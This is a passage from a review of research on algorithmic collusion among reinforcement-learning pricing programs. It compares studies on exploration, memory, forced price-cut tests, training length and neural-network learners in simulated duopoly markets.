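The model also differs quite a bit from the usual simulations. One seller commits first, the learning seller can work out what other prices would have earned, and total demand doesn't shrink as prices rise. In the 2020 study, both programs learn at the same time and only from the prices they charge. The order of moves matters. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that when both sellers use common no-regret algorithms that favour the prices with the best average record, prices converge to the competitive level, at least for identical products.

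### If the programs never stop exploring

In the standard simulations, a program makes about 1/β random picks in its lifetime, or 250,000 at β = 4 × 10⁻⁶, and then keeps whatever strategy it has by then. Xu and Zhao examine what memoryless programs would do if they kept making random picks forever at a tiny constant rate.

The analysis covers two identical sellers in markets where undercutting pays and the higher-priced seller earns a fixed minimum. Without exploration, any price, including the monopoly price, can last forever once both sellers charge it and rate it highest. With exploration, a single random price from one seller is enough to upset any of these high-price outcomes, and a chain of such upsets leads to the competitive price. Leaving the competitive outcome takes two random prices at nearly the same time. As the exploration rate approaches zero, such pairs become vanishingly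 rare compared with single random prices, so in the long run the sellers spend almost all their time at the competitive price.

The long run can take extremely long to arrive because of how Q-learning updates its table. At a discount factor of 0.95, even a price that earns nothing gets a new estimate worth 95 percent of the best entry. Random trials therefore keep inflating the entries of unprofitable low prices. When the sellers undercut each other down to such a price, its entry proves too high, and both jump back to higher prices. The entry falls a little each time this happens, but further random trials inflate it again.

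Xu and Zhao describe the process as a random walk that ends at the competitive price. When the discount factor is high, the walk moves away from that price more often than towards it. In their simulations with 100 prices, the time taken to reach the competitive price grew faster than exponentially as the discount factor rose. Preventing just one seller from trying unprofitable prices shortened the wait to a manageable length.

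High prices among such programs are therefore temporary in theory, but they may last longer than any real market. They can also end sooner, since the memoryless programs in the 2020 study ended up close to the competitive price. The theorem applies to memoryless programs in the two-price market but not to the demand function of the 2020 study, under which the more expensive seller still keeps some customers. Xu and Zhao say that a companion paper extends their result to such demand. The theorem also does not cover programs with memory, or exploration rules that try a price less often the lower its entry is.

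The exploration rule matters. Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025), in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, study memoryless programs in a prisoner's dilemma under Boltzmann exploration, in which the probability of an action rises smoothly with its estimated value. In one run with a discount factor of 0.8, the programs began with a strong tendency to cooperate and seemed to settle on almost constant cooperation. This lasted for about two million steps, so a run stopped after one million would have appeared to show stable cooperation. Eventually one program defected most of the time while the other still cooperated fairly often, and finally both fell into an oscillation that never ended.

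Goll and colleagues attribute the delay to the programs rarely updating the entry for an action they seldom take, so the entry lags far behind its true value and takes a very long time to catch up. The oscillation has a similar cause, because each program is always adjusting to what its rival did some time ago. In their mathematical model, programs with a discount factor below about 0.75 settle down instead of oscillating, each cooperating about 23 percent of the time. The cooperative phase did not appear when the starting entries were high. Cooperation is temporary in this model, as in Xu and Zhao's, but steady competition doesn't necessarily follow.

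### Programs with memory

When programs can react to the past, what they observe can determine whether they learn to compete. *Reinforcement Learning and Collusion* (Possnig, 2023) analyses firms that choose quantities in a market with random price fluctuations. The firms' programs use actor-critic learning, which stores the strategy separately from the value estimates and gradually shifts it towards actions with higher estimated values.

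If the programs see only last period's price, they can learn the competitive outcome as long as a firm's best output does not respond too strongly to its rival's output, which is the case in textbook markets. Possnig then constructs a richer signal with two possible values, whose movements are more sensitive to what the firms do. With this signal, small departures from the competitive outcome grow, and the programs never settle there. Under further conditions, they have a positive probability of learning a collusive equilibrium, in which they produce little after one value of the signal and punish each other with high output after the other. In Possnig's simulations, programs that started close to the competitive outcome ended up near the collusive one.

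Possnig shows only that programs with little information can learn to compete, not that they must. The Q-learning programs of Calzolari and colleagues colluded even though they saw only last period's price. Q-learning also has no separate strategy to adjust gradually, as Possnig's method does, so its preferred action changes abruptly when one entry in its table overtakes another.

The most general result for Q-learning itself is closely related to the folk theorem, a classic result about repeated games. Under the folk theorem, if players are patient enough, almost any division of profits can be an equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than the others could hold it down to. *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2024) proves that Q-learning programs can sustain practically all of these outcomes with a probability as close to 1 as one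 likes, if they have a long enough memory and their learning rates are small and decline over time.

The programs must also begin with tables close to those of the equilibrium. In effect, their tables already contain the collusive strategy, and the theorem guarantees that further learning will not destroy it. Programs in the standard simulations start without that strategy and have a constant learning rate. The result shows that stable collusion between Q-learning programs is mathematically possible, as are stable competition and nearly everything in between, but it does not show which outcome untrained programs are likely to reach.

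Chica, Guo and Lerman (2025), in *Learning to Charge More*, study programs that start untrained and remember the last round. The programs explore by the Boltzmann rule for a fixed number of rounds, then always charge the price with the highest entry. Chica and colleagues prove that a high price becomes permanent if two conditions hold when exploration ends. First, the high price has the highest entry both in the current situation and after a round in which every seller charged it. Second, after such a round, no other price has an entry above the value of earning the high-price profit forever.

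In the two-price market that value is 6.75. Permanently undercutting a rival that never reacts would be worth 7.36, but each program chooses prices using its learned estimates, and its estimate for the low price usually starts at only 5.908. A program that rarely tries undercutting after a high-price round may not discover the higher value before exploration ends, and it cannot discover it afterwards.

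Chica and colleagues also prove that programs whose entries all start at zero have a positive probability of meeting both conditions. They do so by following one sequence of events, in which every seller happens to pick the high price in every exploratory round. With two sellers and fifteen prices, the chance of this is 1 in 225 in the first round alone, so the proof shows that such a lock-in is possible but not that it is common. They classify this lock-in as spurious collusion. The same argument shows that the competitive price can become permanent if the sellers happen to pick it instead.

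## Tests of whether the learned strategies punish price cuts

Q-learning programs can keep prices high with or without punishing price cuts, so identifying which kind of collusion the 2020 study produced requires examining the learned strategies. Chica and colleagues describe three kinds of strategy that can sustain high prices. Grim trigger and "increasing policies" involve reward and punishment, while naive collusion does not. The main evidence that the 2020 programs had learned to punish is the forced-deviation test, in which a single forced price cut led to a short price war and left the undercutting seller worse off. That result is easy to reproduce. Schildknecht (2026), in *Tacit Algorithmic Collusion*, rebuilt the simulation in Python and found the same price war and recovery. Researchers disagree about what the price war means.

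### The same price war from other strategies

Den Boer and colleagues first object that the best-known graph of the price war averages 1,000 sessions. An average can fall and recover smoothly even if many individual sessions do something else. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso have since largely answered this objection by checking each pair of learners separately. In their replication, the rival lowered its price after a forced cut in 1,013 of 1,024 pairs.

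The other objection is about logic. In the two-price market, suppose both sellers charge the low price after a round in which seller 1 undercut seller 2, and the high price otherwise. A forced price cut by seller 1 then has the following effects.

| Round | Seller 1 charges | Seller 2 charges | Seller 1 earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 1.925 | 1.925 | 0.3375 |
| Forced cut | 1.473 | 1.925 | 0.3679 |
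| Next round | 1.473 | 1.473 | 0.2229 |
| All later rounds | 1.925 | 1.925 | 0.3375 |

When seller 1 cuts its price, seller 2 responds with a low price, both prices then recover, and the cut is unprofitable at any discount factor above about 0.27. Calvano and colleagues took these features as signs of collusion. Yet the two strategies are not in equilibrium, because seller 1 keeps charging the high price when seller 2 undercuts it. Seller 2 could therefore charge the low price in every round and earn 0.3679 instead of 0.3375.

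This example proves that the price pattern alone doesn't establish a collusive equilibrium, but it is less convincing as an explanation of the 2020 results. In the example, seller 2 deters seller 1 from cutting its price, but seller 1 doesn't deter seller 2. If the researchers forced seller 2 to cut its price, seller 1 would not react. If such lopsided pairs were common, a test that forces one seller in each pair to cut its price would find no reaction about half the time. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found no price drop in only about 1 percent of pairs.

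Den Boer and colleagues also want tests of permanent price increases and cuts. Calvano and colleagues had run a partial version of such a test in the appendix to the 2020 study, where they forced one program to charge the competitive price for five rounds. The average response looked much like the response to a one-round cut. In the version of their paper published in 2026, den Boer and colleagues accept that Q-learning can learn collusive equilibria, but say it does so only on timescales too long to matter for the firm's objective. The two groups therefore agree that punishment can develop, but disagree about how often it does and how much a price war proves.

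### Price rises lead to price wars too

Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, found that when one program raised its price, the other responded with the same kind of aggressive price war that follows a price cut.

A cartel would have little reason to punish a price increase. Suppose both sellers charge 1.78 and earn 0.322 each. If one raises its price to about 1.93, its own profit drops to about 0.26, while its rival gains customers and earns about 0.40. No threat is needed to deter the increase, because it already lowers the seller's own profit.

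Epivent and Lambin also found that programs may settle on outcomes worse than competition and punish departures from them. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, this happened when the list of available prices extended further below the competitive level, and the programs then punished moves up towards the competitive price. Epivent and Lambin acknowledge that such behaviour can be part of an equilibrium, but it has little in common with how human cartels are known to work. Lambin went further in a conference talk, arguing that simultaneous learning causes the high prices and that the apparent punishment is spurious.

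The programs do respond slightly more harshly to price cuts than to price rises. When Calvano and colleagues averaged the learned strategies of pairs that had settled at 1.78, they found the harshest responses after large price cuts and milder ones after price rises. In Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's replication, the rival's price fell to about 1.47 on average after a cut and to about 1.51 after a rise. This difference is small, given that a cut takes customers from the rival and a rise sends it new ones.

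The responses may be similar because a price cut and a price rise can lead to the same situation, after which the rest of the price war is identical. Calvano and colleagues traced the path back to the usual prices from each of the 225 situations. The median path took five rounds, and many paths ran through the same few situations. On a measure of how many shortest routes pass through each situation, the top five accounted for more than half of the total.

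### The case for genuine collusion

In 2023, Calvano and colleagues defended their interpretation by testing again, in a different market, whether high prices disappear when programs lack the memory or patience needed to punish price cuts.

They compared the random exploration of the 2020 study with optimistic initialisation, a way of exploring that involves no randomness. Every entry in the program's table starts above its true value, so any price the program tries turns out worse than its entry indicated. The program lowers that entry and moves on to another price whose entry is now higher, until its estimates match the profits it earns.

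The products in this market are identical, each unit costs sellers 1, and buyers pay at most 2. With fifteen available prices, memoryless programs should settle at about 1.07, the lowest price above cost. Under random exploration they almost always did, and they never settled more than one price step higher. With optimistic initialisation, their prices stayed well above cost.

Calvano and colleagues then gave the programs a one-round memory and varied the discount factor, which sets how much they value future profits. With optimistic initialisation, prices were high even when the discount factor was close to zero, so punishment could not have been the reason. Under random exploration, impatient programs priced competitively, and prices rose with patience until profits exceeded 80 percent of the monopoly level. Forced price cuts led to punishment under random exploration, but not among the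 memoryless or impatient programs with optimistic initialisation.

The comparison across discount factors is the strongest part of this defence, because it is hard to see why a failure to explore would disappear whenever the programs became impatient. The memoryless programs again had the advantage of much smaller tables. In the 2020 appendix, Calvano and colleagues offset most of this advantage by shortening the memoryless programs' exploration, and the profit gain was still only 0.185.

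A weakness of the 2023 simulations is that the programs explored little. At the stated speed, β = 4 × 10⁻⁴, a program makes about 2,500 random picks in total, fewer than the 3,375 entries in the table of a program with memory. The entries for unusual situations must therefore mostly reflect their starting values or a handful of visits, so it is doubtful that such a program has learned a carefully calibrated threat for each of these situations.

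Calvano and colleagues also responded to the finding about price rises. They still consider the collusion genuine, because even grim trigger punishes a seller for raising its price. But they call it puzzling that programs would learn to do this by trial and error, and they leave the explanation to further research. Their reply does not show that the programs' response to price cuts keeps prices high.

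### Tests with learning switched off

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) examined that question directly. They trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the 2020 market for two million rounds each, then froze each program's strategy by switching off learning and exploration. A frozen strategy lists one price for each of the 225 situations, so its response to any event can be calculated exactly.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso first confirmed the earlier findings. The average price index was 0.668. After a forced one-round cut, 98 percent of pairs returned to their previous prices or cycle of prices, on average within 4.7 rounds. The cut was unprofitable in 946 pairs, or 92 percent. On average, it gained 0.035 but lost 0.208 in later rounds, a net loss of 0.173. That loss is just under 3 percent of discounted profit at the usual prices, close to the 3 to 4 percent reported in 2020. In 960 pairs, the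 rival also cut its price after a forced price rise, which agrees with Epivent and Lambin.

They then asked how strongly the return to high prices indicates punishment. When both strategies are frozen, each of the 225 possible situations leads to exactly one next situation, so prices must eventually either stay constant or cycle. For 914 pairs of strategies, or 89 percent, the final prices were the same whichever situation the pair started from, so prices would return to them after any disturbance.

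To test whether this was just a property of small tables, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso made 1,024 pairs of tables filled with random numbers from the same range. They applied the same forced changes to both groups.

| | Trained pairs | Random tables |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of different end points | 1.13 | 3.39 |
| Share of situations leading to the main end point | 99.3% | 77.5% |
| Returned to the earlier prices | 99.2% | 70.4% |
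| Average rounds until return | 5.14 | 14.08 |
| Returns that ended at a price index above 0.3 | 94.2% | 68.2% |

Even algorithms with untrained Q-tables usually return to their earlier prices after a price cut, so the return is poor evidence of a deliberate strategy. Training makes the return faster, more reliable and more likely to end at a high price.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso call this the pivotal test and conclude that the programs return to high prices because of how their tables fit together, whatever caused the disturbance. But always returning to high prices doesn't rule out punishment. Win-stay-lose-shift also leads back to high prices from every situation in the two-price market, yet it deters price cuts. The comparison with random tables removes one argument for punishment but isn't strong evidence against it.

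To check whether the tables could have held a punishing strategy, they wrote two by hand in a table of the same size. The forgiving one charges the competitive price whenever the rival's last price was below a threshold and otherwise cooperates. The unforgiving one never stops punishing once it starts, and uses its own last price to keep track of whether punishment has begun. Against a rival that undercut for five rounds and then went back to cooperating, the forgiving strategy punished for exactly five rounds and the unforgiving one punished for good. So a one-round memory is enough for a recognisable rule of punishment. The hand-built tables showed clear bands of high and low prices, while the learned ones looked random except at the prices where the pair had settled.

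Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also compared the price each program set in response to its rival's price with the price that would earn the most in a single round. The average rank correlation was weak, at 0.18, and individual values ranged from −0.70 to 0.84. This is little evidence against punishment, since a program playing grim trigger wouldn't follow the single-round optimum either.

### Programs facing a rival that punishes

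In another test, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched each trained program with a scripted rival that followed grim trigger. They started the game at a cooperative price, which the rival would maintain indefinitely if the program did too. If the game begins at random prices, grim trigger treats the first price it encounters as a defection and charges the competitive price from then on, so it can't be told apart from a rival that never cooperates.

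Of the 2,048 programs, 1,577 (77 percent) undercut this rival within four rounds, which triggered permanent punishment. Across nine scripted rivals, the average price index was only 0.155, ranging from 0.12 against a rival that always charged the competitive price to 0.22 against one that always charged the monopoly price.

The programs evidently haven't learned a general rule that undercutting invites retaliation, but they may still be able to deter, or be deterred by, the partner they trained with. A program that settled at 1.78 with its partner has seldom encountered other prices since exploration faded, and it tends to charge a low price in any unfamiliar situation. It would probably undercut grim trigger at a different starting price even if it had learned not to undercut at 1.78. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that programs from different training runs mostly fail to keep prices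 high together, which also suggests that what they learn is specific to the partner they trained with.

### The best plan against a frozen rival

The most important result is about whether price cuts are profitable. In the 2020 test, the program cuts its price once and then returns to its learned strategy. A seller that wanted to exploit its rival could instead choose its price in every later round with the rival's reaction in mind.

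Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best such plan for each program, holding its partner's strategy fixed. They used dynamic programming, which finds the best price in each situation by considering both immediate and later profits. Compared with staying at the usual prices, the best plan raised discounted profit by an average of 17.5 percent, with a median of 16.2 percent and a maximum of 93.7 percent. Only 124 of the 2,048 programs were already playing a best reply, and both programs did so in only one pair.

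An invented example shows how a long plan can be profitable even when a single price cut isn't. Both sellers charge 1.78 and earn 0.322 per round. Seller 1 cuts its price to 1.58, and seller 2 responds with 1.54. If seller 1 then follows its old strategy, it joins a price war and loses more than it gained. But suppose seller 2's table has a flaw: if seller 1 charges 1.62 during the price war, seller 2 raises its price to 1.89 and stays there as long as seller 1 keeps charging 1.62. Seller 1 then earns 0.353 from the cut, about 0.24 in the next round and about 0.40 in every round after that. At a discount factor of 0.95, the plan is worth about a fifth more than staying at 1.78.

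The way programs explore makes such flaws likely. Late in training, random picks are rare and mostly isolated. A program regularly learns what happens when it changes its price once and then returns to its usual strategy, but it seldom tries two unfamiliar prices in a row. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso describe the entries for unusual situations as practically untrained. They suggest that the programs are in a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each program's estimates are correct for the prices it actually charges, while its estimates for other prices go untested.

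The rival's reaction only partly deters price cuts. It makes a one-round cut unprofitable, whereas such a cut would be profitable against a seller that always charges the monopoly price. But it doesn't make undercutting unprofitable in general, as genuine collusion requires. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso call the deterrence incomplete, genuine for the one-round cut and spurious for the most profitable undercutting plan. Some proposed remedies nevertheless assume the disputed claim that the programs punish price cuts. For example, the method in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) penalises programs for reacting differently to defection and cooperation.

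### Can both sets of figures be right?

A gain of 17.5 percent seems hard to reconcile with the 2020 study, in which programs gave up only 0.2 percent of their long-run profit and both played a best reply in about half the sessions. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the two studies measured different things. As they read the 2020 procedure, it measures how much a program could gain if it started from the usual prices, changed its price once and then returned to its learned strategy. Their own calculation allows any number of further changes.

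The arithmetic supports this explanation, since small losses at each step can add up to the gains that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found. The gain from a long plan is the sum of the gains from its individual steps, with each later step discounted. At a discount factor of 0.95, the weights add up to 20, so steps that each improve long-run profit by just 0.9 percent would together improve it by about 18 percent. Most of these steps take place in unusual situations, where the average loss reported in 2020 was just under 2 percent.

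But the explanation depends on their reading of the 2020 procedure, whose wording is ambiguous. The appendix by Calvano and colleagues defines the loss as the difference between the learned strategy's profit and the profit from a best reply. Taken literally, a best reply includes long plans, and the two results would then conflict. The published description of the calculation mentions a system of linear equations, which fits the one-step reading better, because choosing the best price in every later situation would make the equations non-linear. If the one-step reading is right, the 2020 study also overstated the number of sessions in equilibrium.

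Differences in training account for part of the gap. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso stopped training after two million rounds and restarted play from a random situation every 10,000 rounds. The 2020 programs played without interruption until their strategies stabilised. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five pairs by the original rule, the average gain from the best plan fell to 10.4 percent, and the one-round cut was unprofitable in all five, as before. Five pairs are too few for a precise estimate, but the gain is still about fifty times the size of the 0.2 percent loss from 2020.

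The calculation also assumes that the deviating seller knows its rival's response in all 225 situations, and that the rival does not adapt while the seller exploits it. A firm facing an unknown program would have to discover the profitable plan by experimenting with real prices, and could lose money doing so. High prices might therefore last even though a more profitable plan exists. Customers would be no better off, but the high prices would result partly from ignorance of a profitable opportunity and partly from fear of a price war.

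The results apply to tabular Q-learning in one market, with one demand function, fifteen prices and a discount factor of 0.95. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso varied the number of available prices only to measure the effect on the prices charged, which were lower when the programs had more prices to choose from. Programs that use neural networks instead of tables could generalise from familiar situations to unfamiliar ones, which might make their punishments more consistent or just flawed in different ways. Most of the tests would work on such programs too, but the argument that prices must eventually repeat relies on a finite table.

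## Simulations that change the training: length, exploration and learning rule

At the midpoint of the settings that Calvano and colleagues tried in their 2020 study, the programs needed 850,000 rounds on average before their strategies stopped changing. They needed about 400,000 with little exploration and several million with a great deal. Hettich (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion: Insights from Deep Learning*, converts the 850,000 rounds into calendar time. Amazon's interface for pricing software allowed at most 30 price changes an hour, and at that rate they would take more than three years. At one change an hour, they would take 97 years. Hettich adds that a product stays on Amazon for 15 to 30 days on average, long enough for at most 21,600 changes.

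Visiting every table entry takes only a small part of this time. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, calculates that a program picking prices at random would visit each of its 3,375 entries 20 times in 67,500 rounds. Most of the remaining time passes while exploration fades, because programs cannot learn to collude while their rivals still price mostly at random.

### What distant profits are worth

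The delay also conflicts with the programs' own objective, which is to maximise discounted profit. At a discount factor of 0.95, profit 100 rounds ahead has a weight of

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006,

or 0.6 percent of the weight of profit earned now. At 30 price changes an hour, 100 rounds last three hours and twenty minutes. Profit 850,000 rounds ahead has a weight of about 10⁻¹⁸⁹³⁵. Den Boer and colleagues therefore regard the gains from collusion as irrelevant to a firm with this objective.

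No real firm discounts so steeply. At 30 changes an hour, an annual interest rate of 5 percent corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.9999998 per round. Raising the discount factor would fix this, but it slows learning. If both sellers keep charging the monopoly price, each update of the entry for that price closes a share α(1 − δ) of the gap between the entry and its final value, where α is the learning rate and δ is the discount factor. With a learning rate of 0.15 and a discount factor of 0.95, the share is 0.75 percent, and the gap halves in 92 updates. Den Boer and colleagues calculate that the discount factor must be about 0.999975 for profits 400,000 rounds ahead to matter. Halving the gap then takes about 185,000 updates of the same entry.

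As the discount factor approached 1 in den Boer and colleagues' simulations, the profit gain in the fifteen-price market stayed between 0.70 and 0.90. In the two-price market, the share of runs ending in a punishing equilibrium fell to zero, even when exploration faded ten times more slowly. Realistic patience seems to leave high prices largely intact but eliminate the punishment strategies that were supposed to explain them, although the two results come from different markets.

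### Do the years matter?

One of Calvano and colleagues' several replies to the objection about time is that prices rise long before the strategies settle. As a benchmark, they calculated what the programs would have earned during training if they had charged the competitive price whenever they were not exploring. Actual profits slightly exceeded this benchmark early in training, and the gap then grew. This reply works well as evidence of harm to customers, who pay the higher prices from then on. It gives less support to the claim about punishment, because punishing strategies are not in equilibrium until exploration has faded considerably.

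Firms can also train their programs in a simulated market before using them in a real one. A complete training session in the 2020 study took a few seconds of computer time, so the calculation in years applies only to programs that learn from real customers. But the simulated market would have to resemble the real one, and a program trained offline may lose most of its coordination against a rival it was not trained with.

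Financial markets are much faster than online retail, and millions of rounds could take place in them within days or hours. But Calvano and colleagues concede that their model does not describe such markets, where firms usually have less power over prices. Large language models also avoid the delay, because they are already trained when a firm starts using them.

### How much exploration?

A firm that wants results sooner could make exploration fade faster. Den Boer and colleagues tested this in the two-price market, with 1,000 runs at each speed.

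| Speed at which exploration fades (β) | Random picks per program | Win-stay-lose-shift available from round | Share of runs ending in a punishing equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 1,000,000 | 1,230,860 | 55% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 | 123,086 | 54% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 | 12,309 | 46% |
| 10⁻³ | 1,000 | 1,231 | 16% |
| 10⁻² | 100 | 123 | 1% |

The 43 percent reported earlier for β = 10⁻⁴ comes from a separate set of runs. Programs that stop exploring early hardly ever learn to punish. Beyond a certain point, more exploration makes little difference, since the last tenfold increase adds only one percentage point.

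Other shortcuts also failed. Den Boer and colleagues started the exploration rate at 0.29 instead of 1, so that win-stay-lose-shift was an equilibrium from the start. The programs still learned slowly, and only about 36 percent of runs reached that strategy, compared with 41 percent when the rate started at 1. Fixing the rate at 0.1 led to much less collusion.

These results bear on the argument that the programs collude because they explore too little. Den Boer and colleagues attribute a version of it to Abada and Lambin, whose *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?* (2023) names insufficient exploration as one cause of high prices. If too little exploration were the main cause in these markets, longer exploration should lower prices, but in the two-price market it made punishing strategies more common. In the 2020 study, the profit gain tended to be highest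 when the programs explored extensively and revised their estimates slowly, although taking either too far reduced it.

The timing of exploration may be a bigger problem than the amount. Lambin attributes the high prices to simultaneous learning, and Calvano and colleagues acknowledge a related difficulty. When one program experiments more, the other's profits become noisier and it learns less from them. The noise falls late in training, but by then the programs rarely try two unfamiliar prices in a row. More exploration of the same kind therefore doesn't guarantee that they will find a profitable way to undercut.

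### Starting values

A program's starting entries also matter. Besides the standard entries, Calvano and colleagues tried entries calculated for a rival who always charges the competitive price and for one who plays grim trigger. These produced the lowest profit gains, though still well above 0.70. When all entries started at a high constant and the programs made no random picks, they colluded almost perfectly. This is weak evidence of punishment, because the same researchers later found that optimistic starting values keep prices high even among programs that cannot punish.

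Hettich started every entry at zero and obtained a profit gain of 0.67 with two sellers, not far below the 2020 results. The gap was much larger with more sellers. Three sellers reached 0.30, compared with 0.64 in the 2020 study, and four reached 0.27, compared with 0.56. Hettich's programs also stopped exploring about twice as fast, so the starting values may explain only part of the gap. Still, the finding that three or four programs collude substantially is more sensitive to the training than the finding for two.

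### Learning from prices not charged

Q-learning normally updates one entry per round, which is called asynchronous updating. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Design on Pricing* (2024), Asker, Fershtman and Pakes used synchronous updating, in which each program also calculates what every other price would have earned against the rival's actual price that round and updates those entries too. Den Boer and colleagues report that synchronous programs learn faster and reach competitive prices.

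In the two-price market, the low price earns more than the high one in any single round, whatever the rival charges. A synchronous program without memory compares the two prices in every round, so it soon learns to charge the low one. An ordinary program learns only about the price it charged. Synchronous updating also removes spontaneous coupling, which depends on outdated estimates for prices that the programs rarely charge.

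According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, Asker and colleagues establish this result only for myopic programs, which give no weight to future profit and so can produce only spurious collusion. Pai, Ramaswamy and Victoria (2025), in *A Critique of Reinforcement-Learning Approaches to Collusion in Oligopoly*, stress the finding that asynchronous programs charged high prices even where genuine collusion was impossible. The comparison therefore identifies a cause of spurious collusion, which is that the programs lack information about the profit from prices they don't charge.

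The same reasoning doesn't apply to patient programs with memory. Against a rival that follows grim trigger, cutting the price is worth less in the long run than keeping it high. A synchronous program that has learned this won't cut its price just because the cut would have earned more in the current round. Den Boer and colleagues cite Asker and colleagues as a sign that slightly more intelligent programs would compete, but that conclusion is too broad to draw from myopic programs.

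Synchronous updating also requires information that the 2020 programs did not have. A program can calculate what another price would have earned only if it has the demand function or an estimate of it. A firm with good sales data may be able to estimate demand, but its estimates will contain errors that the simulated programs avoid.

### Longer price lists

Real sellers can choose among far more than fifteen prices. Calvano and colleagues extended the list to 100 prices and still found a profit gain of 0.70. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran a similar test in 2026, with 1,024 pairs for each list, and found a much steeper decline in profit gain.

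| Number of prices | Entries in each table | Average price index |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3,375 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 125,000 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 0.24 |
| 200 | 8,000,000 | 0.23 |

Part of the disagreement comes from the use of different measures. If both sellers charge the same price, a price index of 0.24 corresponds to a price of about 1.58 and a profit gain of about 0.38. Expressed as profit gains, the results for 100 prices are therefore roughly 0.70 and 0.38, which is still a large difference.

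The length of training probably accounts for much of the rest. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso stopped after two million rounds, however long the list of prices was. A table for 200 prices has four times as many entries as there were rounds, so most entries were never updated. The 2020 programs could train for up to a billion rounds if their strategies had not stabilised.

The final price also suggests that the programs with the longest price lists had learned very little. The standard starting entries favour a price of about 1.58 in every situation. With 100 or 200 prices, almost every pair ended at that price, and the standard deviation of the price index across pairs was below 0.003. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso interpret the decline as weaker coordination. If their programs began with the standard entries, a simpler explanation is that they hardly moved from where they started.

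The 2020 result has a similar weakness. Calvano and colleagues did not make exploration fade more slowly for the longer list of prices, so each program made about 250,000 random picks for a table of a million entries. They say the programs would have needed more experimentation to learn equally well. Neither figure reliably indicates what well-trained programs would charge with 100 prices to choose from.

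A longer memory also enlarges the table, and a larger table can evidently raise or lower prices. Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2025), in *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained Q-learning programs for a million rounds with memories of one, two and three rounds. A longer memory led to lower prices when the programs remembered both sellers' prices, but to higher prices when each remembered only its own. A program that remembers only its own prices cannot respond to a rival's price cut, so these higher prices must reflect spurious collusion.

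### Neural networks instead of tables

Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, which calculates its estimates from a much smaller set of adjustable numbers. One observation then also changes the estimates for similar prices and situations, so the program doesn't have to visit every entry. Calvano and colleagues expected such programs to learn faster. Three studies have tested them in the 2020 market with two sellers, and their results differ widely.

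| Study | Learning method | Rounds | Average profit gain | Evidence on punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hettich | Q-learning | 1,000,000 | 0.67 | not reported |
| Hettich | Deep Q-network | 100,000 | 0.63 | price war after a forced cut |
| Deng and colleagues | Q-learning | 1,000,000 | about 0.6 | not tested |
| Deng and colleagues | Deep Q-network | 100,000 | about 0.1 | not tested |
| Deng and colleagues | Proximal policy optimisation | 100,000 | near 0 | not tested |
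| Frick | Proximal policy optimisation | about 5,000 | above 0.80 | high prices whatever the rival does |
| Frick | Soft actor-critic | 50,000 | about 0.30 | 36% of forced cuts unprofitable |

A deep Q-network, the direct successor of the Q-learning table, stores recent rounds in a memory called a replay buffer and learns from random samples of them. In Hettich's simulations, prices first fell towards the competitive level, then began to rise after about 20,000 rounds. At 30 price changes an hour, 20,000 rounds take about 28 days and the full 100,000 take 139 days.

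Hettich also ran the forced-deviation test. On average, the rival responded to a price cut by lowering its own price, and both prices were almost back to their old level within five rounds. The average strategy resembled win-stay-lose-shift, since after both programs had charged low prices, they raised them together. These results are averages over 50 runs and cover only a one-round cut, so they don't show whether undercutting for several rounds would be profitable.

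Deng and colleagues used the same kind of program in the same market and found almost no collusion. Their profit gain of 0.1 is about what the spacing of the fifteen prices produces by itself. They suggest that sampling old rounds at random prevents the programs from settling on high prices. This can't be the whole explanation, because Hettich's programs sampled old rounds too.

The settings are a more likely reason. Hettich searched systematically for a suitable learning rate and buffer size, and found that programs with small buffers charged nearly competitive prices. Deng and colleagues used one standard network design for all their deep-learning programs and deliberately did not tune it for each method. Hettich's programs also maximised average profit per round, whereas those of Deng and colleagues maximised discounted profit. When Hettich tried both objectives against a rival that always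 played tit-for-tat, only the discounting program's results kept fluctuating. A firm would presumably also tune its program for profit, so the untuned result from Deng and colleagues may understate the risk of collusion.

Deng and colleagues also varied the market. With identical products, the profit gain of the deep Q-networks rose to about 0.3, while proximal policy optimisation stayed near 0. When each seller could also supply only a limited quantity, both methods reached 0.3 or slightly more. Ordinary Q-learning reached about 0.5 in both markets. Each result comes from only 20 runs, but the ranking agrees with *Collusion by mistake* (Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov, 2024), which den Boer and colleagues summarise as finding that more sophisticated algorithms tend to defect to competitive prices.

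Results conflict most sharply for proximal policy optimisation, which adjusts the pricing strategy directly in small steps. Programs using it priced competitively in Deng and colleagues' simulations but exceeded a profit gain of 0.80 within about 5,000 rounds in Frick's. Frick notes that the programs in the latter simulations charged high prices unconditionally, so a rival could have exploited them. Deng and colleagues measured profits at the end of a run twenty times as long, by which time the programs may have learned to exploit such pricing. They also restricted the programs to fifteen prices, so the length of training is not the only possible explanation.

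### Fast learning with punishment?

Frick's main experiment uses soft actor-critic, in which one network estimates the value of prices and another chooses them from a continuous range. The program receives a bonus for unpredictability, so it learns how much to explore as part of its strategy. It can experiment more in unfamiliar situations and less where it has already learned which prices work. Like Hettich's programs, it maximises average profit, so its learning doesn't depend on a discount factor.

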